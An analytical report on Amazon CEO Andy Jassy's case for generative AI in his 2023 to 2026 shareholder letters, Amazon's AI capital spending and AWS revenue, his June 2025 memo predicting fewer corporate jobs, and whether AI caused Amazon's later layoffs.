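# Andy Jassy on generative AI at Amazon and the shrinking of its corporate workforce

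## Jassy's case for generative AI in his shareholder letters, and the money behind it

Andy Jassy, the president and chief executive of Amazon, joined the American retail and cloud computing company in May 1997. He founded and ran its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and became chief executive in July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy spotlights AI growth, space opportunities* (2024). He then took over the yearly letter to shareholders, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, began in 1997. From 2023 onward, Jassy used the letter to argue that generative AI would change nearly everything Amazon offers its customers and, as the bills grew, to defend Amazon's spending on it.

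Generative AI produces text, code, images or speech in response to a request. Much of it runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. An AI agent is software that uses AI to carry out tasks for a user or another system, rather than only answer questions. A model learns during training, and using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. AWS rents out computing power, storage and databases over the internet, so customers don't need to build their own data centres. For training and inference, it rents out Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips. Its Bedrock service also offers models from many developers, including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

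### The four letters

Jassy's April 2023 shareholder letter discussed generative AI in one long paragraph near the end. He pointed out that Amazon had used machine learning for 25 years, in product recommendations, warehouse routes and the Alexa voice assistant. He wrote that many more companies would now adopt the technology because the new models could learn and recall across a very wide range of subjects. He believed generative AI would transform virtually every customer experience, and predicted that language models would be "a big deal" for customers, shareholders and Amazon. He said he could fill a whole letter with the subject, but he gave no AI revenue figure or timetable.

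In the same letter, Jassy reported that Amazon had eliminated 27,000 corporate roles. He attributed the cuts to a review of each business's long-term returns, which also led Amazon to close its bookshops and its Amazon Care health service. He did not connect the cuts with AI. Amazon could therefore cut office jobs on this scale for ordinary business reasons, which is relevant to its later cuts. He wrote nothing about AI safety or regulation, except to promise that companies building on AWS would have its usual security and privacy features.

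A year later, in his April 2024 letter, Jassy set out a theory of where the money would come from. He built the letter around "primitives", Amazon's word for basic building blocks that each do one thing well and that developers can combine. AWS had started this way in 2006, with one service that stored data and another that rented out computing power. Jassy presented generative AI as the next set of primitives and sorted it into three layers. At the bottom, AWS sells chips and software to companies that build their own models. In the middle, Bedrock serves companies that want to adapt somebody else's model to their own data. At the top are finished applications, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and its coding assistant Q.

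Jassy expected other companies to build the vast majority of generative AI applications, and he wanted AWS to supply those companies. He thought it could because they would build generative AI in the cloud from the start, whereas they had to move their older software there at some cost and effort.

In the 2024 letter, Jassy treated safety as a product feature. He mentioned Guardrails, a Bedrock tool that lets customers limit the questions an application will answer, and told readers not to underestimate security, since customers' models hold some of their most sensitive data. Both protect the customer's business but don't address how someone might misuse a very capable model. He also quoted with approval a 2003 planning document in which AWS declined to load its building blocks with constraints meant to stop developers from hurting themselves. That remark was about general software services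 and came nearly twenty years before ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to read it as an AI policy. Still, Jassy presented generative AI as the next set of such blocks without asking whether the same principle should apply. He did not discuss regulation or AI's effect on jobs.

By April 2025 investors wanted to know why Amazon was spending so much so quickly, and Jassy addressed the question in that month's shareholder letter. He argued that if Amazon exists to improve customers' lives, and AI will reinvent every customer experience, then Amazon has to invest in AI deeply and broadly. Its teams were already building more than 1,000 generative AI applications. He also explained that AWS has to buy data centres and chips many months before it can charge customers for using them, and then collects revenue for years, so when demand jumps, spending rises before revenue does.

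Jassy's argument depends mostly on the premise that AI will reinvent every customer experience, which he supported with examples and growth rates more than evidence of returns. AWS's AI revenue had reached several billion dollars a year and was more than doubling annually. He predicted that the change would take more than a year or two to be complete, but less than ten. He also expected total spending on AI to rise even as each use became much cheaper, because lower prices for storage and computing had led AWS's customers to buy more of both.

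In his 2025 letter, Jassy wrote that companies were first using AI for "productivity and cost avoidance", in customer service and translation for example, and that this was saving them a lot of money. Presumably much of that money had been going on wages, though he did not say so. Elsewhere in the letter he said he wanted fewer managers for each employee doing the work, and he praised leaders who get the most done with the fewest resources. He did not connect these ideas until June, when he told staff in a memo that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce. The letter does not discuss AI safety or regulation.

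Jassy made his fullest case in Amazon's April 2026 shareholder letter, which GeekWire's *Not on a hunch* calls a "data-heavy defense" of the company's biggest bets. He argued that AI was not over-hyped, was not a bubble, and would bring attractive returns, "at least for Amazon". He then listed six "truths" that he considered hard to debate.

Jassy's first truth was that no technology had ever spread faster than AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and had more than 900 million a week by the time he wrote. He compared AI to electricity. When Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, most people saw a better way to light a room and did not foresee that electricity would reorganise every factory, home and industry, which took 40 years. Jassy wrote that AI "may have comparable impact" and appeared to be moving ten times faster.

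Taken literally, ten times faster than electricity's 40 years is four years, so the economy would be reorganised around AI by about the end of 2026, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Jassy hedged, and surely did not mean this as a forecast. But his comparison mixes two measures. His figures for AI count users and revenue, which show how fast people adopted it, while his 40 years for electricity is the time factories and homes needed to reorganise around it. People could easily adopt AI ten times faster than they did electricity, even if the speedup in reorganising the economy is much smaller.

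The other five truths are about Amazon:

- Companies were choosing AWS for AI, partly because they already kept their data and applications there.
- AWS could have grown faster with more capacity. Two large customers had asked to buy all of its 2026 supply of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.
- Amazon's own chips had a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of more than $20 billion. At scale Jassy expected Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending.
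- Fast growth uses up cash at first, for the reason he had given in 2025.
- Customers had already committed themselves to buying a substantial portion of what AWS was about to build.

Jassy again left out AI safety and regulation. He also left out job losses, although Amazon had laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026, and wrote only that it had "worked to flatten our organization". One anecdote in the letter shows the kind of labour saving he had in mind. The Bedrock team needed a new inference engine, which Jassy thought would normally take 40 people about a year to build. Six engineers using Amazon's AI coding service Kiro delivered it in 76 days, or roughly one and a quarter person-years of work instead of 40. Jassy's estimate of 40 was never tested, and he described the six engineers as very skilled, so the ratio is no guide to the average team.

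### Spending against revenue

Amazon's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets, was $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In April 2026, Jassy planned to spend about $200 billion that year. He put AWS's AI revenue at an annual rate of more than $15 billion, which is about 7.5 cents for every dollar of capital expenditure planned for 2026, or about 12 cents for every dollar spent in 2025. Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying those assets, fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025.

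The ratio is crude because Amazon's capital budget also covers robots and satellites, and the $15 billion excludes whatever AI earns for Amazon's shop and advertising. A data centre built in 2026 will also bring in revenue for decades. But revenue is not profit, and by Jassy's own figures the chips and servers last only five or six years. For the investment to pay off, the 7.5 cents would soon have to grow several times over.

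Jassy's reply was partly about timing. AWS pays for its equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill anyone for it. In a hypothetical case, a data centre costs $10 billion, starts earning a year later and then returns $3 billion in cash every year, so it recovers its cost within five years. If the company doubles its building each year, it spends $10 billion more than it takes in during the first year, $17 billion more in the second and $31 billion more in the third, even though each data centre is a sound investment. If it stops building in the fourth year, it collects $21 billion that year.

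The trouble is that the first three years would look much the same if the customers were never going to come in sufficient numbers. Falling free cash flow fits Jassy's account and it fits a bubble. (The assumed lifetimes matter too. In 2025 Jassy gave data centres a useful life of at least 15 to 20 years; in 2026 he gave them more than 30, without explaining the change. A longer life makes the same building look like a better investment.)

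This is why Jassy relied so heavily on customer commitments in 2026. He wrote that Amazon was not investing $200 billion "on a hunch" and cited a commitment from OpenAI of more than $100 billion. He did not say how large the "substantial portion" of committed spending was. Amazon's shares still rose more than 5% on the day of the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026).

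In July Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* that the extra $20 billion came from higher prices for memory and other data centre components, so the increase did not reflect bigger ambitions. Jassy told investors that even this sum would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Amazon's (2026) results, published on 29 October, show how both parts of the argument had changed since his April letter.

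| | April 2026 letter | October 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue, run rate | $142 billion | $184 billion |
| AWS growth on a year earlier | 24% | 39.3% |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | about $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Free cash flow over twelve months | $11 billion | minus $42.4 billion |

Amazon reports AWS as one business, so the October comparison has to include all AWS revenue, not just revenue from AI. By that measure, AWS's revenue run rate rose from 71 cents to 84 cents for each dollar of planned spending.

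A better test allows for the delay between spending and billing. In the twelve months to September 2025, Amazon spent about $116 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives. Over the following twelve months, AWS's annual revenue run rate grew by about $52 billion, or some 45 cents for each dollar spent the year before, even though part of that spending was not on AWS. AWS's operating profit for the quarter also rose, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. These figures support Jassy's case, as does the longer trend, since AWS grew by only 13% in 2023. The next test will be harder because Amazon spent about $211 billion over the latest twelve months, and it will have to charge the cost of that equipment against profits as it comes into use.

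Investors were not reassured, and the shares fell by as much as 7% in after-hours trading, which D'Innocenzio attributed to worries about the core business and spending on AI. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, also cited weak advertising growth and a more general fear of a bubble. Jassy responded with bigger forecasts, projecting that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and pass $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Two years at 40% would take the current run rate to about $360 billion. AWS would then have to grow by 40% a year for three more years to reach $1 trillion in five years, or by about 14% a year for eight more to reach it in ten.

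AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in work that customers had contracted for but it had yet to deliver, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October call. Amazon also expected its capital expenditure to rise significantly again in 2027.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of that backlog comes from Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns. In the autumn of 2023 Anthropic announced that it would build, train and run its future models on Amazon's AI chips, and Jassy named the company as a leading customer in his letter the following April. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2025. By October 2026 it had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Herrera's summary of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether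 or not it uses what it pays for. That commitment averages $11 billion a year and makes up more than a quarter of the $389.9 billion Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers.

The stake also affects Amazon's reported profit. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon booked $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments. A year later, without gains on that scale, net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, even though operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion.

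Sceptics can fairly call the money circular, because some of the demand that Jassy cites as proof starts out as Amazon's own cash. If Amazon pays in everything it has promised, its $33 billion will equal 30% of Anthropic's minimum commitment. But the other 70% has to come from elsewhere, and Anthropic owes it regardless of use, which makes the contract firmer than a forecast. Concentration seems to me a bigger weakness than circularity.

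OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised AWS more than $210 billion. If the AWS backlog counts both contracts in full, they make up over a third of it. AWS will receive the full amount only if both companies, which are still young, can keep paying for many years.

Jassy has avoided betting on one developer. On the October call he predicted that six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers would use several (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, Bedrock earns money whichever model leads. He also reportedly warned about Anthropic's models in June 2026, despite Amazon's investment in the company.

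### Reading letters to investors

Amazon attached the April 2023 letter to a securities filing under Regulation FD, the US rule against giving some investors important news before others (Amazon, *2022 Letter to Shareholders*, 2023). Jassy's letters are therefore deliberate public statements, and readers can check many of their figures against the accounts. The letters are good evidence of what he is willing to defend. He has made the same prediction about customer experiences four years in a row, and has committed steadily larger sums of Amazon's money on the strength of it.

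The shareholder letters are poor evidence of what Jassy thinks about anything that does not help the case for investing. Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026) pointed out that the latest letter had little or nothing on the independent merchants who account for most of the products sold on Amazon. That does not mean Jassy thinks them unimportant, and his silence on AI regulation and the dangers of advanced models should be read with the same caution. The April 2025 letter did not forecast that AI would reduce Amazon's office staff, but two months later Jassy told staff that he expected it to.

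## The June 2025 memo on AI agents and office jobs

Jassy emailed Amazon's employees about generative AI on Tuesday 17 June 2025. *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks* (Day and Soper, 2025) reported the same afternoon that he expected the technology to shrink the company's workforce, and Amazon published the full text of the memo. Most of it covers the same material as his April shareholder letter, with a long list of AI products for shoppers, sellers, advertisers and cloud customers. The forecast about jobs is one short paragraph near the end.

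### The argument

Jassy did not lay the memo out step by step, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Amazon already uses generative AI in virtually every part of the company. It has built or is building more than 1,000 AI services and applications, a small fraction of what it will eventually have.
2. AI agents will take over routine tasks such as searching, summarising, writing code, spotting anomalies and translating. There will be billions of them, in every company and field.
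3. Employees will then start almost everything from a more advanced point, so Amazon can invent more, and faster.
4. Amazon wants to operate like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams that move quickly.
5. Some of today's jobs will therefore need fewer people, and other kinds of job will need more. In the next few years the corporate total will fall.

The first step supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The count of 1,000 includes both finished and unfinished projects, and most of Jassy's examples are products for customers. For uses inside the company, he cited inventory placement, demand forecasts, warehouse robots, a customer service chatbot and product pages. He did not name any office team that was doing the same work with fewer people.

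The fourth step is a preference, and Jassy can act on it. A chief executive who predicts a smaller workforce is partly announcing what he means to do. His forecast is therefore more likely to come true than an outside economist's, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do.

### What he forecast and what he left open

The forecast covers Amazon's office staff, about 350,000 people in late 2025, but not the far larger number who work in warehouses and delivery. Jassy gave no figure and no date beyond "the next few years", so either a 2% fall by 2029 or a 40% fall by 2027 would fit the forecast. He also didn't say how much of the reduction would come from layoffs and how much from hiring fewer people as others leave.

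Jassy expected a smaller workforce in the next few years but did not claim to know what would happen after that, writing that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time".

Jassy tied the reduction to "efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company", so a smaller workforce alone would not prove him right. Amazon had already made large cuts to its office staff for other reasons.

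### From efficiency to a smaller total

The last step in the memo's argument is the weakest, because if each employee gets more done, Amazon can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. The staff it needs equals the work it wants done divided by the work each person does.

Suppose that after three years AI lets each of the 350,000 office staff do 25% more. The 25% is invented, but the pattern would be the same with any other figure:

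| Growth in office work over three years | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| 10% | 308,000 |
| 25% | 350,000 |
| 40% | 392,000 |

Total headcount falls only if the work grows more slowly than output per person, which in this example means less than about 7.7% a year. Jassy did not say how fast he expected the work to grow. It could grow quickly, since in his third step he wanted agents to widen the range of things Amazon attempts. He had also argued in April that customers buy more computing as it gets cheaper. In the example, office work becomes a fifth cheaper at unchanged salaries. If Amazon then wanted over 25% more of it, the company would need more staff.

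Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, argued in June 2026 that AI would lead to labour shortages across the economy, because people have "endless" things to do and AI would lower the barriers that stop them, according to The Business Times' *AI will lead to labour shortages, Amazon founder Bezos says* (2026). He and Jassy could both be right, since workers Amazon no longer needs may find jobs at other companies.

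Jassy's position also has some merit. Revenue can grow much faster than office work, because AWS does not need twice as many lawyers and accountants to rent out twice as many chips. And a company that prefers small teams may choose to use its gains to cut costs even when it has plenty of ideas left to pursue.

Better evidence on efficiency came in 2026. GeekWire described an engineer on the Kiro team who built a notification feature in a day and a half when the estimate had been four weeks. That is about 13 times faster, counting four weeks as 20 working days. GeekWire also reported that the new Bedrock inference engine in Jassy's April 2026 letter was originally expected to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. That is 30 to 45 person-years, a range that includes Jassy's figure of 40.

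These are showcase projects, though, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job. In a June 2026 Platformer interview, *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, AWS chief Matt Garman said that teams that rely heavily on AI now spend the smallest part of their time on coding, and more of it on deciding what to build and "babysitting deployments" (releases of new software into live use). If coding once took 30% of an engineer's week and now goes 13 times faster, the engineer gets only about 38% more done overall, though a gain of that size could still remove many jobs.

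### What Jassy asked of employees, and how they answered

Jassy told employees to be curious about AI, take training, use it "whenever you can" and work out how to "get more done with scrappier teams". He recalled the lean teams of his early days at Amazon. He wrote that employees who embraced the change would be "well-positioned to have high impact", though this did not guarantee them a job.

Many of the replies on Amazon's internal Slack channels were sour. Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks*, citing messages seen by Business Insider, quotes one employee who said there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than reading that AI would replace their job. Another asked whether Amazon would also have fewer senior vice presidents. A few thought AI could replace middle managers without anyone noticing.

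The most substantial complaint, shown in the table above, came from employees who said Amazon was choosing to use AI to cut staff when it could have expanded what existing teams accomplish. One called this the opposite of "Think Big", an Amazon leadership principle. Reporters picked these messages, so they can't show how common such views were. The complaint is still a good one, because Jassy didn't explain in the memo why Amazon would use its gains from AI to cut staff rather than to do more with the teams it had.

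In late November 2025, more than 1,000 employees anonymously signed an open letter to Jassy and his senior team that objected to an "aggressive rollout" of AI. They accused Amazon of forcing staff to use the technology while working towards a smaller workforce, of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, and of helping to create a more militarised surveillance state (Fortune, 2025). They wanted "ethical AI working groups" that would give employees a voice in how Amazon uses AI, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025). Shibu's *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (2025) reports that Amazon responded by defending its climate and AI investments.

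The signers ranged from IT support technicians to cashiers at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain. They made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees, so the letter is weak evidence of what most staff thought. But it shows that by then some employees saw the pressure to use AI and the threat to their jobs as parts of the same policy.

Amazon set up internal leaderboards of AI use, and some employees reportedly ran pointless tasks on an agent platform called Meshclaw to raise their scores. Garman told Platformer that Amazon had measured the wrong thing and quickly switched to measuring other outputs. Staff also have a Slack channel where they mock the company's AI coding product and call its output "slop", according to 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer*. If the tools produce work that others have to redo, usage figures will overstate the efficiency gains that Jassy's forecast depends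 on.

Amazon's guidance has since moved away from counting AI use. In October 2026, its engineering leaders revised the role guideline for software developers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explained that the outcome matters most, whichever tools an engineer uses.

Amazon has also tried to make adapting to AI look achievable. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti (2026), recounted writing 100,000 lines of code with AI after 25 years without programming. She added that Amazon was investing $2.5 billion to prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. That is at most $50 per person, and nearly all of those people must be outside Amazon's workforce.

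### Garman's more cheerful line

Garman has sounded much less worried about office jobs than Jassy did in his memo. In 2025 he called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard". He argued in the Platformer interview that junior staff are the cheapest to employ, are willing to learn new tools and have no bad habits yet. Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026.

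Casey Newton, who was interviewing Garman, asked him about a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Garman replied that half of white-collar jobs may change, but that this is different from wiping them out. He said Excel ended the work of people who calculated by hand, and those people learned to use computers. He added that if half of all jobs disappeared, the economy would collapse and there would be no AI either.

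This last argument does not rebut Amodei's claim, which was about half of one group of jobs, because an economy could lose those without collapsing. Newton also countered the Excel example with word processors, which forced whole pools of typists to find other work. When asked how many of today's professions have similar work that people could move into, Garman said he did not know, but that whenever he looked into it he saw Amazon hiring more.

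Little of this contradicts the memo. The 11,000 recruits equal about 3% of Amazon's office staff, and interns are temporary. A company can hire thousands of juniors and still shrink if more people leave than join, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before Garman spoke. Garman conceded that one of his own products, an AI recruiter that schedules and conducts interviews without human involvement, "absolutely is automating away jobs" and, he said, replacing them with new things to do. He does disagree with Jassy about the net effect on jobs. Garman is confident of growth, while Jassy wrote in the memo that he expected a fall.

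### How the forecast changed

Jassy first restated the memo's message within two weeks, in a television interview with CNBC's Jim Cramer. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs* (Edwards, 2025) reported him saying that fewer people would work in jobs the technology automates, but that there would be new jobs elsewhere, including in robotics and AI. On Amazon's earnings call of 31 July, he promised that AI would make "all our teammates' jobs more enjoyable". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ’embrace’ AI*, heard a change of tone. But Jassy had already written in the memo that agents would make jobs "even more exciting and fun", so his emphasis had changed more than his view. When Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs that October, he blamed culture, not AI, according to *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,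 2025).

By early 2026 Jassy was talking about jobs in general. Block, a financial technology company, had announced that it would lay off 40% of its staff, more than 4,000 people, because smaller teams with AI could do more. Jassy told CNBC that he had not yet "digested" the news, but he thought that for many jobs of the past 20 or 30 years "you won't need as many human beings", according to Business Chief's *Andy Jassy on 'Working Through' the AI Jobs Transition*. He also expected new occupations to appear, and gave the example of cloud solutions architects, who did not exist 15 years earlier and now number perhaps 100,000 or more, according to The Daily Star's *AI will replace some jobs but create new ones, Amazon CEO says*. The example shows that new technology creates occupations, but not that they outnumber the jobs lost, which Jassy did not count.

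He repeated the claim in India in June 2026, in a CNBC-TV18 interview titled *AI Will Replace Some Jobs, But Create New Ones Too*. This time he expected the way people do their jobs to be very different every year for the next five to ten years. Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says AI Will Replace Some Jobs* quotes his new example, the experts in law, finance and medicine whom AI developers hire to train models. The example is awkward because those experts are teaching models to do work like their own, so their new jobs may be short-lived and their colleagues may lose their jobs too.

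In the memo, Jassy had described agents as "teammates" that would automate tasks. He was blunter at Harvard Business School in September, where he predicted "agents doing a lot of jobs that humans are doing today". *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that he did not think this would leave humans without jobs, because people would still do the critical reasoning and decide what to build. A month later, on the podcast The a16z Show, he said of AI that young people could not "wish it away", but would still need human judgment, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can’t run away from AI* (Fore, 2026).

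On the same podcast, Jassy came closest to filling the gap in the memo's argument. 叶, in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, quotes him in Chinese translation as saying that fewer people would do the same work, that Amazon would not add people as it grew the way it had before, and that teams would be smaller because models could do 80% of the work. Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), gives a stronger version, that the number of people in conventional jobs at large companies is certain to keep falling, though even this leaves room for growth in other jobs.

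Jassy's forecast now covers almost every profession, not just Amazon's office jobs. He has become more definite about agents replacing people in particular jobs, but less definite about Amazon's total corporate workforce shrinking. He has not withdrawn that prediction, but in these later appearances he spoke of fewer people per job or per unit of growth. If Amazon's business doubled while its office staff grew by 10%, his October remark would hold and his June 2025 forecast would be wrong.

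## Amazon's job cuts since the memo, and whether AI caused them

Four months after the memo, Amazon began the largest corporate layoffs in its history. It cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026, and has made smaller cuts every few months since. The shares below are based on 350,000 office staff throughout, although Amazon may have had a different number in 2022.

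| Date | Jobs cut | Share of office staff | Where the cuts fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2023 | 27,000 | 7.7% | Most of the first 18,000 in human resources and stores |
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | 4.0% | Devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources, AWS |
| November 2025 | 84 in Washington state | under 0.1% | Engineers, recruiters, programme managers, designers |
| January 2026 | about 16,000 | 4.6% | AWS, retail, Prime services, human resources |
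| May and June 2026 | 57 in Washington state | under 0.1% | Engineers, product managers, marketing staff |
| July 2026 | undisclosed | unknown | Artificial general intelligence unit |
| August 2026 | 121 in Washington state | under 0.1% | Office and warehouse jobs |
| October 2026 | under 1,000 | under 0.3% | Customer service, seller support, retail engineering |
| December 2026 | under 1,000 | under 0.3% | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources |

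Amazon announced the two largest rounds itself but did not publish a full list of affected units. Employees named the October 2025 units to Reuters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The January units come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Layoffs After Email Leak Sows Confusion*. Reuters reported the size and units of the December 2026 round, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). For the October 2026 round, Sinkewicz (2026) gave the size in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, and Bishop (2026) named the teams in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.

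The other small entries come mostly from notices that employers must send the state before large layoffs. *Amazon Discloses 84 Washington Job Cuts, Separate From October Layoffs* (Particle.news) covers the November 2025 notice, GeekWire covers the one for May and June, and *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026) covers the one in August. The table omits a notice of 95 Washington job cuts in November 2026 because those jobs belong to the October retail round, which Amazon confirmed to Bishop (2026, *Filing*).

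The October 2025 and January 2026 rounds together come to 8.6% of Amazon's office staff. The smaller rounds of known size add at most about 2,300 jobs, or less than 0.7%, though Amazon may have made other small cuts outside Washington.

The cuts of 2022 and 2023 were 90% as large as the two big later rounds, and generative AI can have played almost no part in them. Jassy announced the first 18,000 in early January 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon layoffs to hit 18,000 people* (2023). ChatGPT had been released only five weeks earlier. The size of the later cuts is therefore no evidence that AI caused them.

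### The reasons Amazon gave

Galetti announced the cuts in a message to staff that Amazon published on 28 October 2025. She presented them as the next step in a year-long effort to remove layers and bureaucracy, and to shift resources to Amazon's "biggest bets". To explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner. She did not write that AI was doing the work of the people who were leaving.

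Two days later, on Amazon's earnings call, the analyst Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI asked whether efficiencies from AI would let Amazon keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven", and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" (Amazon, 2025). He said the reason was culture, because Amazon had grown so fast that it had acquired too many layers of management. In his view, layers weaken the "ownership" of the people doing the work, who should be making most of the "two-way door" decisions, those a company can easily reverse. He did not answer Mahaney's question about future headcount.

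Jassy's answer is compatible with Galetti's message, although many reports treated it as a contradiction. He also ended by saying that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean, flat and fast. Both used AI as a reason to hurry, without claiming that it had replaced the staff.

Galetti's January 2026 message, published by Amazon (2026), did not mention AI. It explained that some teams had finished reorganising in October and others had needed until January. Her closest reference to the subject was to a world "changing faster than ever". A draft email by Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, had reached staff early by mistake in a calendar invitation. It gave the same reason for the cuts, which was to have fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy. The leak shows that the explanation was consistent inside the company, but it does not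 reveal private reasoning, because Aubrey had written the email for staff.

Galetti also told employees that Amazon did not plan to make broad cuts every few months. The rounds of cuts whose size is known have so far been consistent with that.

Amazon confirmed the July cuts in its artificial general intelligence unit but did not say how many people they affected or where, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Spokesperson Brad Glasser said Amazon had adjusted some teams in the December round because the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities" (KIRO 7, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026), a reason that could apply to almost any reorganisation. Grace L.'s *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says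 AI Isn't to Blame* (2026) reports that Amazon traces its bureaucracy to the pandemic hiring boom, whereas Microsoft has named AI spending as one reason for its own cuts.

### Four possible causes

Amazon may have cut jobs because AI is doing work that people used to do. It may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, built up too many layers of management, or wanted the money for data centres. Each cause would leave somewhat different evidence.

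| Cause | Jobs that should go | Would Amazon refill them? | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Those AI does well, such as coding and customer service | No | Holds up or grows with fewer people |
| Overhiring | Those in teams that grew fastest | No | Little change |
| Too many layers | Managers | No, other managers take over their teams | Little change, but faster decisions |
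| Money for data centres | Costly jobs, and those in weaker businesses | Perhaps, once cash is less tight | Likely to fall where the cuts are deep |

Three of the four causes would have the same effect on whether Amazon refills the jobs, and their effects on output are hard to distinguish from outside the company. That leaves which jobs Amazon cut, and the best evidence for this is its notices to Washington state. They list 2,303 jobs for October 2025 and 2,198 for January 2026, together about 15% of the jobs cut in the two rounds.

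More than 500 of the jobs Amazon cut in Washington in October, or about 22%, had manager-level titles, according to GeekWire. The January list included many people with the titles "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" in software and product teams, which GeekWire took as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. This supports Jassy's account that the cuts were meant to remove layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also cut junior engineers, who aren't a layer of management. Software engineers were the largest group in both rounds, with more than 600 in October, or about 26%. In January they included hundreds of people in grades I to III of "software dev engineer", according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*.

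**Overhiring.** Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites. If it had reached about 350,000 by 2022, Amazon had added about 233,000 office jobs in five years. Its large cuts since then total 57,000, about a quarter of that growth, so Amazon quite possibly still had more people than it wanted in 2025. But three years is a long time to leave an obvious surplus in place, which weakens this explanation. Overhiring is also hard to separate from layers, since Jassy said that the rapid growth had produced them.

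Engineers' prominence in the layoff notices fits the explanation that AI was doing the work, because coding is among the things AI does best. But the notices don't list the jobs Amazon kept. If engineers made up more than 26% of its office staff in Washington, they lost jobs at a lower rate than other office staff there in October. Amazon had launched Kiro, its AI coding tool, only that July, which left little time for it to make thousands of people unnecessary by October.

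AI is a more plausible cause of the October 2026 retail cuts. Jassy had named customer service as one area where companies were already saving money with AI, and by October the tools were much more capable. But Amazon has not shown that AI took over the work of those teams. The December cuts fell on human resources and the stores business, the two areas that lost the most jobs in January 2023, so they could just as well continue an older pattern.

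The July cuts removed people who were working on AI, so none of the four causes fits well. A change of priorities within the unit would explain the cuts better.

Hiring and output are only weak evidence of whether AI caused the cuts. In May 2026 Amazon still had more job openings than any other company in Washington state, while Microsoft's openings had fallen 46%, according to OPB (2026). So many openings would be odd if AI had made large numbers of Amazon's office staff redundant, though the count does not show whether Amazon refilled the jobs it had cut. AWS grew faster in the year after the October 2025 layoffs, so the layoffs did no obvious damage, but its revenue depends far more on how many chips it can install than on how many people work in its offices.

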